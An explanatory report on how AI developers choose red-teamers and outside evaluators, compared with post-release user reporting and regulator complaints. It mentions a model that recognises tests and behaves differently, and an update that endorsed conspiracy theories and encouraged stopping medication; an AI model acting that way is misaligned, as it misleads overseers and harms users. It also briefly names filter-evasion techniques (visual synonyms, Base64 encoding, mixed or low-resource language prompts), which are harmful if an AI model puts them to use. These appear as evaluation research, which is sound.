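# Who should take part in red-teaming AI systems before release, and how user reporting after release compares

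## What red-teaming and user reporting are

Red-teaming an AI system is a structured effort to find its flaws and harmful behaviour by trying to provoke them. The people who do it are called red-teamers or testers, and the group a developer chooses for one exercise is a cohort. In user reporting, someone who runs into a problem, either while using a system or because of someone else's use of it, tells an organisation that might do something about it.

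CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its vault. If the team succeeds, the bank has found a weakness. If it fails, the bank has some evidence that its defences work, though how much depends on what the team was free to try. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope. A bank worried that a smooth talker will persuade an employee to open the vault provides personnel files instead, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. The two banks have different threat models, meaning statements of which harm the organisers fear, to whom, and caused by whom or what. An AI threat model doesn't have to involve malice. CSET's examples include a malicious user who gets an image editor to produce intimate pictures of a real person without consent, and an ordinary user who believes a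 chatbot's false legal advice and acts on it in court.

The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. AI developers began using it in earnest in 2022. OpenAI has invited outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 that year, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Less than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker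 conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI companies for mostly testing what they have already built, whereas military red teams existed to question a plan before anyone carried it out. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) makes much the same criticism of public red-teaming events, where people may judge a finished system but cannot help shape one still in development.

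People in the field disagree about what counts as red-teaming. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since repealed, defined it as organised testing for flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that this definition leaves out nearly everything an organiser has to decide, including which harms to look for and who besides the developers should take part. They compared six exercises on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepMind and others. Some had a narrow target, such as national security risks, while others asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour of any sort.

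Red-teamers deliberately try to provoke failures, which separates red-teaming from watching people use a product. In a pilot study, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) ran both kinds of test on the same tasks. Field testers asked a meal-planning chatbot for recipes that suited their own diets, while red-teamers tried to make a meal planner recommend ingredients that the user had ruled out.

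### Who does the testing

Five kinds of people and organisations take part:

- Company staff test their own employer's systems.
- Outside experts bring professional knowledge of a field such as medicine, law or cybersecurity.
- Specialist organisations and government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test systems as part of their regular work.
- Members of affected groups bring lived experience, which is knowledge of a harm that comes from having been its target.
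- Public volunteers are whoever signs up or turns up, for instance at a conference.

The kinds of red-teamers overlap. A nurse with a chronic illness could help test a health chatbot as an expert, a patient, or both. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team imitates well-meaning users who run into a failure by accident, as well as attackers. Language models can carry out some of the attacks, and NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists teams of people and AI as a separate type. It also suggests pairing experts with the general public where specialists are hard to recruit, so that the experts check or adapt the prompts the public writes.

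*Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) uses a thought experiment about a healthcare chatbot to explain why it matters who the testers are, even when all of them are trying to break the same system. Engineers from a rival company would probably spot different weaknesses than an academic lab would, and advocates for underserved patients would look for other problems altogether. Feffer and colleagues found something similar in practice. Crowdsourced testers with limited time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones could go untested, while subject experts explored other risks in more detail. The experts also had more time and sometimes had versions of the model without its safeguards, so we can't tell from the six cases how much of the difference came from the people and how much from their working conditions.

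### Ways of reporting

A reporting channel is any standing means by which people can say that a deployed system went wrong. The main forms are these:

- A feedback button lets a user mark a bad response from inside the product.
- A flaw report is a structured account of one problem, with enough detail for someone else to check it.
- A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who find and report valid problems.
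- An incident database collects harmful events involving any AI system, mostly from the news.
- A complaint to a regulator alleges that a system, or the company behind it, has broken the law.
- Aggregated individual reporting means collecting many people's reports about one system and analysing them together in order to act on patterns.

Bug bounties come from computer security and, until recently, were mostly limited to it. In March 2026, OpenAI added a second bounty programme for misuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Its security bounty had by then rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

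Far more people can complain to a regulator, but only about a suspected breach of the law, so bad but lawful treatment by a chatbot doesn't qualify. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. The right dates from 2 August 2026, when the parts of the Act that lawmakers had neither brought in earlier nor postponed began to apply (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's AI Office has its own complaint form for some systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* says complainants must give the country and a detailed description of the alleged infringement, and can't use the form for breaches of other EU or national laws.

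Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) named aggregated individual reporting, the least familiar item on the list, in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They borrowed the idea from fields such as vaccine safety, where one patient's reaction proves little, so officials look for reactions that occur more often than expected. In June 2025 they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

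Incident databases resemble user reporting in that outsiders can submit entries to some of them and anyone can read the results, but their entries describe news events rather than one person's experience with one system. Dai and colleagues give the example of an entry in the AI Incident Database about the New Orleans police, who had used facial-recognition software despite a ban. The harm in that entry is the department's decision to use the software, and the entry doesn't show how often the software picked the wrong face, or whose. They also imagine a user report from someone whose partner has been hearing from a chatbot, for two weeks, that he is a "chosen one". A hundred such reports about the same chatbot could show in what sort of conversation the problem arises and whether it began with a particular update. The same number of news events, each about a different system, would give little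 more than a count of events by type.

Some databases also choose incidents by the amount of media coverage, as NIST observed in its 2024 profile for generative AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant in NIST's 2025 workshops on monitoring made the same criticism, and that another still didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security hole. The databases are still useful, because a person whose face the police have scanned may never find out, and in that case a journalist is a better source than the person harmed.

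### Before and after release

The affected population is everyone a deployed system can harm, including people who never use it. For a bank's lending algorithm, it includes loan applicants, and for software that writes up doctors' appointments, it includes patients as well as clinicians. The main contrast Dai and colleagues draw is that red-teaming often happens before release and asks predefined groups for help, whereas the reporting they propose is open to everyone in the affected population for as long as the system is in use.

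User reporting is open in that anyone may report a problem, but people still have to notice the problem, know that a channel exists and think reporting is worth the trouble. Openness gives developers a chance to hear about uses that nobody thought to test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began to complain online that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem in advance. It withdrew the update about a week later, with no formal reporting system involved.

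Some of those users had deliberately given the model absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far it would go, which Dai and colleagues describe as informal red-teaming. Other practices also combine features of red-teaming and user reporting. A bug bounty accepts reports after release, often from anyone, but it pays people to search deliberately for problems. A field test can take place before release with a recruited group, but the participants use the system normally.

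Developers can also red-team a model after its release, and Ahmad and colleagues list this among the kinds of access that testers may have. These tests are more realistic because only the released product has every safeguard in place, including the monitoring and enforcement that a test version may lack. But users have the model by then, so any flaw the testers find may already have hurt someone.

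### Coverage and quality

Coverage is one of two measures for comparing testers with reporters. It is the share of a system's real harms, and of the groups harmed, that a method reveals. Suppose a city's housing-benefit chatbot harms four groups of residents in ten distinct ways. Testers find six of the ten harms, but all six affect only one group, residents who write in English. They have covered 60% of the harms and a quarter of the groups. The 60% figure counts every harm equally, so it may overstate how well the testers did if one of the four harms they missed is causing people to lose their homes.

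In practice, the organisers don't have a list of all ten, so they can only estimate coverage or argue about it, and the argument is often about who did the testing. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) discusses a common criticism of in-house red-teaming, that the teams may lack diversity or know too much about what they are testing, and that they may sort harms into the developer's categories when users would have chosen different ones.

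Quality is the extent to which findings or reports are valid, reproducible and specific enough to act on. For example, one resident might write to the city that the chatbot "got my appeal wrong", while another sends the date, her exact question and the answer, which gave her 60 days to appeal when the rules allow 30. An engineer can do little with the first report, but can use the second to ask the chatbot the same question again.

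Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems can respond differently to the same input, so one attempt to reproduce a reported fault may not be enough. If a mistake appears in one answer out of twenty, a single try will miss it 95% of the time, and even twenty independent tries will miss it more than a third of the time. A failed attempt is therefore weak grounds for dismissing the report. A successful attempt doesn't prove the report right either. If the rules turn out to allow 60 days, the second resident's report is wrong even though it is specific and perfectly reproducible.

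## Choosing experts and outside organisations

Ahmad and colleagues describe step by step how OpenAI chooses its outside testers. They wrote their white paper for the company, so it is a better guide to how OpenAI intends the process to work than to how well it works.

### From threat model to cohort

The process starts with a threat model. OpenAI staff review early test results, problems with earlier models and expected uses of the new one, then divide the possible harms into areas of testing. Ideally, each area has questions for testers to answer. Under bias and fairness, for instance, they might ask whether the model shows bias by race, religion or political affiliation when used for decisions about hiring, education or credit. A question this specific makes it easier to decide whom to invite, such as people who have worked in recruitment or lending.

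Staff set the first priorities because they know the model best. Outside testers join later and can refine or add to these priorities, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

A developer's priorities can greatly change the cohort, as two OpenAI models from 2023 show. For GPT-4, which mainly produces text, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the risk that the model would act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it had more use for people with experience of misleading images and of bias in how pictures portray people. A biochemist well suited to testing GPT-4 would have had little to do on DALL-E 3.

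Ahmad and colleagues say the ideal cohort may vary in education level, gender, age, geographic location and languages spoken, as well as professional background. No exercise can cover every combination. An organiser who wanted one tester for each combination of five professions, four regions and three age bands would need 60 people, and adding ten languages would raise that to 600. Organisers therefore have to decide which combinations matter for the harm in question, which is hard to do with a vague threat model.

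OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red-teamers for GPT-4o, a model that people can talk to aloud. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Some of those languages probably had only one or two speakers in the group, so what OpenAI learnt about the model in them would have depended on what those few people thought to try.

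OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network in 2023 so that it wouldn't have to start each search for experts from scratch. Its open call covered fields from chemistry and law to child safety and linguistics. Applicants didn't need technical ability or experience with AI. The company wanted demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, no conflicts of interest, a range of backgrounds and countries, and fluency in more than one language. Members might give as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI paid them for their time on projects. OpenAI picked the members for each project, so joining the network didn't entitle anyone to test a particular model. The company promised to emphasise new perspectives in later exercises, which should help if the same people tend to try the same attacks.

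### What testers receive and hand back

OpenAI also has to decide which version of the model the testers get. A chemist can find out what dangerous knowledge the model has before OpenAI adds safeguards, then test afterwards whether a user could extract that knowledge. But early versions can be clumsy to use and may not show everything the finished model can do, and a flaw found in one may be gone by release.

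One way around this is to give testers several versions of the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o testers had various snapshots over several months. For its later model o3, OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch.

The interface affects what testers try. Someone using the ordinary ChatGPT window will behave much like a customer, while access through code lets a tester send prompts in bulk. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several answers to the same prompt side by side. It often lets testers explore as they like when it wants to discover unfamiliar risks, but when it already has a threat model in mind, it may specify the areas to test and the format for results.

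Testers usually hand back the prompts they used and the model's responses, with a category, a risk rating and notes on how they chose the rating. The notes matter because a specialist's rating may be hard for anyone else to check. OpenAI staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the behaviour. If none does, they can write a new policy or change what they want the model to do.

Some of the experts' findings can be turned into reusable tests. After outside testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's defences against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modelled on theirs, then checked automatically whether the system refused or safely rewrote each request. The company could easily rerun the tests on later versions, which makes better use of scarce experts' time. But prompts based on known failures are unlikely to reveal very different ones.

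### Harms that need professional knowledge

Red-teamers write prompts and judge the answers, and the judging more often requires professional training. In biology, OpenAI wants to know whether a model makes a dangerous task faster, cheaper, more accurate or possible with less expertise. To answer that, a tester has to know how hard the task is without the model. Laboratory instructions may sound alarming but already be available in textbooks, or they may contain a mistake that only someone who has done the work would notice. OpenAI therefore had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety.

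Cybersecurity raises the same difficulty. A model may produce code that looks like an attack, but a specialist has to work out whether the weakness it targets exists, whether the code exploits it and whether an attacker could have done as well with existing tools.

In medicine and law, much of the danger comes from people trusting wrong answers. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers in both fields look for overconfidence and invented citations. An invented court case can have a plausible name, date and reference number, so a layperson has no reason to doubt it. A lawyer would know where to look it up, and might notice when a real case doesn't support the model's claim.

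Ahmad and colleagues expect that, as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge the risk of an answer. This will probably make it harder to find testers who are independent as well as qualified, because when fewer people are qualified, those who are will be more likely to have worked with the developer, want to work for it or know its staff.

Some useful findings don't depend on professional expertise. Outside red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI responded with safeguards, and with tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voices. A fraud expert could explain why voice imitation is dangerous, but noticing it probably depended more on having many different people talk to the model.

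Red-teamers working on an earlier DALL-E system got round its defences against sexual images by using what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content but aren't. For violent images, a user might ask for ketchup instead of blood. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. With GPT-4, red-teamers found that the model could read and write text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, which led the company to study whether one model could pass a disguised message to another.

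Government testers have also had some effect. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes with concrete improvements to its systems, after work that included safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI chose all of these examples itself, and a list of successes doesn't show how much the same testers missed.

### Outside organisations working inside the developer

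Until recently, outside organisations often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate:

- A model can do serious damage while only the developer's own staff are using it.
- The risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine through a chat window.
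- A model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had a stake in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But its main example is hard to dismiss. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

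That September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. People with this access are called embedded assessors or evaluators, and their work goes beyond red-teaming. They may read internal documents, examine training records and check whether the evidence supports the developer's safety claims.

In October, Anthropic began working with six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic asks evaluators to be experts in how AI tests can mislead and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators see less than METR does and have more limited rights to publish.

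OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The conditions vary. Transluce, a nonprofit, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, with access that "is not comparable to" an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms under which Apollo may publish.

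| Arrangement | Who chooses the testers | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network (2023) | OpenAI, from people who applied | The model or feature under test | Project work falls under a non-disclosure agreement; OpenAI has published many findings itself |
| METR at Anthropic (2026) | Anthropic chose METR | Employee-like access | Its own reports; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
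| Transluce at OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Its own report, but only on released models; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI chose Apollo | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

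OpenAI chose the training run that METR will examine, but METR sets its own priorities within it, which gives it somewhat more freedom than a fixed list of questions would. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some findings as it goes.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published four areas for assessment and seven principles, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Assessors are supposed to check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff kept to the conditions. Another area is safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The principles give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it.

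Microsoft has recruited more widely through its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which Siva Kumar (2026) describes in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Regional experts could notice problems that safety specialists in San Francisco or London would miss, such as a slur or political rumour known only in one country. How much they add will depend on whether Microsoft lets them choose what to look for.

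METR's first results from Anthropic show that an embedded evaluator can disagree with its host in public, but also that little of the evidence may be published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the material could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions but can't check the reasoning behind them.

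OpenAI's first embedded assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may well catch a model that deceives its developer, but they are a poor way to find out whether a chatbot gives bad advice about a benefits appeal or a drug interaction. To test that, a developer still needs testers with the relevant professional knowledge.

### Rules on using outsiders

The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk. Its preamble lets companies do this testing themselves or use independent outsiders. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is stricter. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. They may skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be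 safe enough, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

Under the code, evaluators are qualified if they know the risk in question, have the technical skill to test models and can keep information secure. A firm could meet that standard without having spoken to anyone the model might harm.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, takes a lighter approach. Large developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, so a company can comply by reporting that it involved them very little. Anthropic also mentions a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

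### How selection goes wrong

The most basic problem is that the developer usually picks both the questions and the people. If OpenAI's staff haven't thought of a harm, they are unlikely to recruit anyone who knows about it, and an open-ended brief only helps if a tester has the right background. Letting outsiders choose their methods is a partial remedy. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes assessors who use their own methods from those who add capacity to the developer's internal testing. A developer that hires only the second kind gets more testing but may not find out if its approach is wrong.

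OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the same power would let a company keep out a well-qualified critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling that apart from a legitimate exclusion.

Confidentiality has a legitimate purpose too. Ahmad and colleagues note that publishing a new jailbreak can help people misuse the model before the developer has fixed it. But the same rules can hide embarrassing findings. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will likewise report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. These rights make it harder for a company to present a restricted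 assessment as a full one, though they don't make the missing evidence public.

Critics of the OpenAI programme also think the assessors will learn too little from employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

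Outside assessors can find less when their access starts late or ends early. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot with OpenAI fell well short of that at six weeks, but the two organisations intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in 2027.

Testers may also have other stakes in the outcome. Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives some researchers and businesses a head start over their rivals. Goodfire is a clearer example. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. He is glad OpenAI is getting Goodfire's help, but thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

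Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a broader complaint about independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't take away. The lack of authority seems the more serious problem, since METR has no regulator behind it as a bank examiner does. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave few competent evaluators, because the field is small. METR's published disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence that the ties haven't silenced it, although both sides consider the risk low, so this wasn't a very hard test.

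Even well-chosen testers can end up with little influence. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers interviewed 17 red-teamers from various organisations about the obstacles they faced. The researchers describe organisations that marginalise vulnerable red-teamers, and subtle risks to vulnerable users that go unnoticed until after release. They attribute much of this to resistance and inertia inside the organisations, which better recruitment wouldn't fix. The interviews can identify such obstacles, but 17 are too few to estimate how common they are.

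Feffer and colleagues (2024) accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. But they consider it close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them, to present red-teaming as the answer to every risk of generative AI, because exercises differ so much in purpose, participants and what happens to the results. On this view, a statement that "100 experts tested the model" is nearly worthless unless the developer also explains what the experts tested, what access they had, and what the developer changed afterwards.

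Developers concede part of this criticism. Ahmad and colleagues cite the paper when they write that red-teaming is not a panacea. They also point out that OpenAI has disclosed details of its exercises in system cards, which are published alongside new models. OpenAI argues in *strengthening safety with external testing* that outside assessors protect it against merely confirming its own beliefs. The DALL-E case is probably a better answer than the system cards or this argument, because testers found a way round the defences and OpenAI strengthened them before release.

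The developer still chose to act in this case. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will at least reach people outside the management. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Ahmad and colleagues want red-teaming paired with thresholds that someone outside the company sets, and with ways to hold developers accountable for the risks testers find.

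## Bringing in the people a system may harm

Professional training lets a chemist check whether a laboratory protocol would work, but it helps less in deciding whether a chatbot's joke about an ethnic minority is an insult. Many researchers think the targets of a harm recognise it better than outsiders do, so they would ask members of that minority.

One argument for including the people a system may harm is that they know more about the harm. Someone who has heard a stereotype all her life will probably notice when a chatbot only hints at it, and will know the situations in which it tends to come up. Another argument is that it is fair to give the people who would suffer from a harm the most say in whether it counts as one. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) use both arguments in *STAR*, but an experiment can only test the one about knowledge. Even if members of a group and outsiders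 gave identical ratings, it might still be fairer to ask the members.

Knowledge could help with two tasks, provoking the system into doing harm and judging whether it did. Weidinger and her co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the two separately.

### Provoking harm and judging it

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary language model, and 286 people rated the results. Many people did both, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. Computer-generated instructions for each conversation specified which rule the red-teamer should make the model break, how aggressive to be and what sort of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group by race, gender or both. The red-teamer chose the topic, and a typical conversation lasted about 16 turns.

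The researchers assigned half of the attacks on the target group to its members and half to outsiders. Members got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, and outsiders in 29%. When any broken rule counted, the rates were 41% for members and 35% for outsiders. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to think that assigning attacks on a group to its own members makes the attacks more successful.

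Members may still have something to add. The instructions had already told everyone which group to target and what kind of harm to aim for, and lived experience may help most with those choices. A success rate also counts a crude insult the same as a realistic one, so it can't show whether members' attacks were closer to what real abusers would write, as the researchers had expected.

Matching mattered more for judging the conversations. Members of the target group normally rated them, but the researchers had outsiders rate some for comparison. Members thought the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a statistically significant gap. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

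The combined result is less clear. Weidinger and colleagues write that members flagged 45% of conversations and outsiders 30%, but their tables show 38% or 39% for outsiders. Even 39% is odd, because outsiders flagged 41% for each kind of harm separately. The result for hate speech is nearly the same in both tables, so that result is safer to rely on.

The members' higher rate isn't necessarily more accurate. The extra cases could be false alarms caused by oversensitivity, and there is no independent list of correct answers to check them against. But the raters' written reasons give the members some support. Members more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes, which an outsider could easily miss. Outsiders were more inclined to excuse a response because it included a disclaimer, but they more often objected when the model didn't challenge something offensive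 the user had said.

Members disagreed among themselves too. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person with the same relevant background read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and reasons. The researchers call this arbitration. They kept all three ratings so that a majority couldn't erase a minority view.

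Across all the rules tested, agreement between raters was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was about the instructions, such as whether a short story that contains a stereotype also promotes it. Arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of picking a side, which helped the researchers find ambiguous rules. The researchers didn't check whether arbitration leads to better verdicts than a simple vote.

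### Harms that aren't on the list

In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave testers more freedom to decide what to look for. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India, mostly away from the capitals and largest cities. Over 12 weeks, more than 500 students submitted about 26,000 AI-generated images that they considered harmful. The form offered standard categories such as violence and stereotyping, but students could also choose "other" and explain the problem in their own words.

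Some of what they reported would be hard to find from a developer's office. When a student asked a model for a picture of an Indian child greeting elders with respect, it drew a handshake, but the student had expected the child to touch the elders' feet. A model asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a Ghanaian ethnic group, showed a white man operating on a sheep. In a training workshop, some Nigerian participants objected to a picture of a cat's eye because they associated cats with witchcraft.

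The researchers met the students' supervisors every week and asked for prompts based on local surroundings and experience. Even so, only 58% of the students' prompts contained a culturally specific reference, compared with 74% in an earlier online contest open to anyone. The students' references were more varied, with more about food, ritual, places and social life, while the contest's focused more on art. Local recruitment therefore seems to have widened the range of cultural references without increasing the share of prompts that contained them.

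Local testers can also report things that their neighbours wouldn't consider harmful. In one submission, a tester objected to a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad, and in another, to someone chewing gum in Singapore. If a developer turned every such report into a rule, its model would refuse many harmless requests. A report from one member of a group is good evidence that the issue exists, but the developer still has to ask other members, and sometimes other groups, what to do about it.

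### Who gets consulted

Many people who build red-teaming tests don't consult anyone outside their own field. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models. All had a background in computer science. A few had worked with biologists or social scientists on other projects, but none had done so for red-teaming.

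The interviewees tended to think about risk to a generic user. They rarely asked whom a harmful answer would hurt, or whether children or older people would be more vulnerable. Ten of them reused existing collections and mostly accepted the definitions of harm that came with them. One interviewee building a dataset about stigmas asked people for examples and read papers on the subject, but his team then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States.

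The people who judged the answers were often chosen for convenience as well. Only eight interviewees reported using human evaluators, who included students, colleagues and anonymous online workers, and most had no particular criteria for choosing them. Given the STAR result on hate speech, this looks like a mistake, at least when testing for abuse of particular groups.

Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are limited evidence of how the large AI companies choose testers. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited people whose datasets or papers were widely downloaded or cited. Gaps in those datasets are likely to carry over into other teams' tests.

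### Languages that few testers speak

The language of an exercise determines who can take part and which failures they can find. All the attacks in STAR were in English. The students in Ghana, Nigeria and India could write in any language, and many mixed English with a local one, as they would in ordinary conversation.

Rastogi and colleagues ran these mixed-language prompts and their English translations through two automatic safety filters. ShieldGemma passed about 39% of the prompts that it flagged in English, and Perspective API passed about 25%. Both filters also flagged some prompts that they passed in English, and for Perspective API these were almost as numerous as the prompts it flagged only in English. The filters therefore seem more erratic than uniformly lenient with mixed language, though machine translation errors may explain some of the changes.

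In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) tested models with 400 openly harmful requests. They wrote or adapted the requests in English and had them translated into Yoruba (spoken by about 42 million people) and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

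| Model | Harmful answers in English | Harmful answers in Yoruba | Harmful answers in Nigerian Pidgin | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

GPT-4o Mini is the clearest case of safety training that didn't carry over to Yoruba. It refused 47% of the requests in English but only 1% in Yoruba, and its rate of harmful answers more than doubled. Qwen3 32B gave very few harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests (last column), and a model that can't follow a question will seldom give a dangerous answer to it. An organiser who counted only harmful answers would have ranked Qwen3 first in Yoruba, ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash,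 which understood nearly everything and still gave few harmful answers.

Each percentage is based on about 120 answers, so differences of a few points mean little. The scores for understanding are also rough. GPT-4o Mini was scored as understanding only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe, and the raters may have counted some of its refusals as failures to understand. The models are now several generations old, so these rates aren't a good guide to the best models of late 2026. The results still show why a developer needs speakers of each language to read the answers, and can't assume that good results in English apply to other languages.

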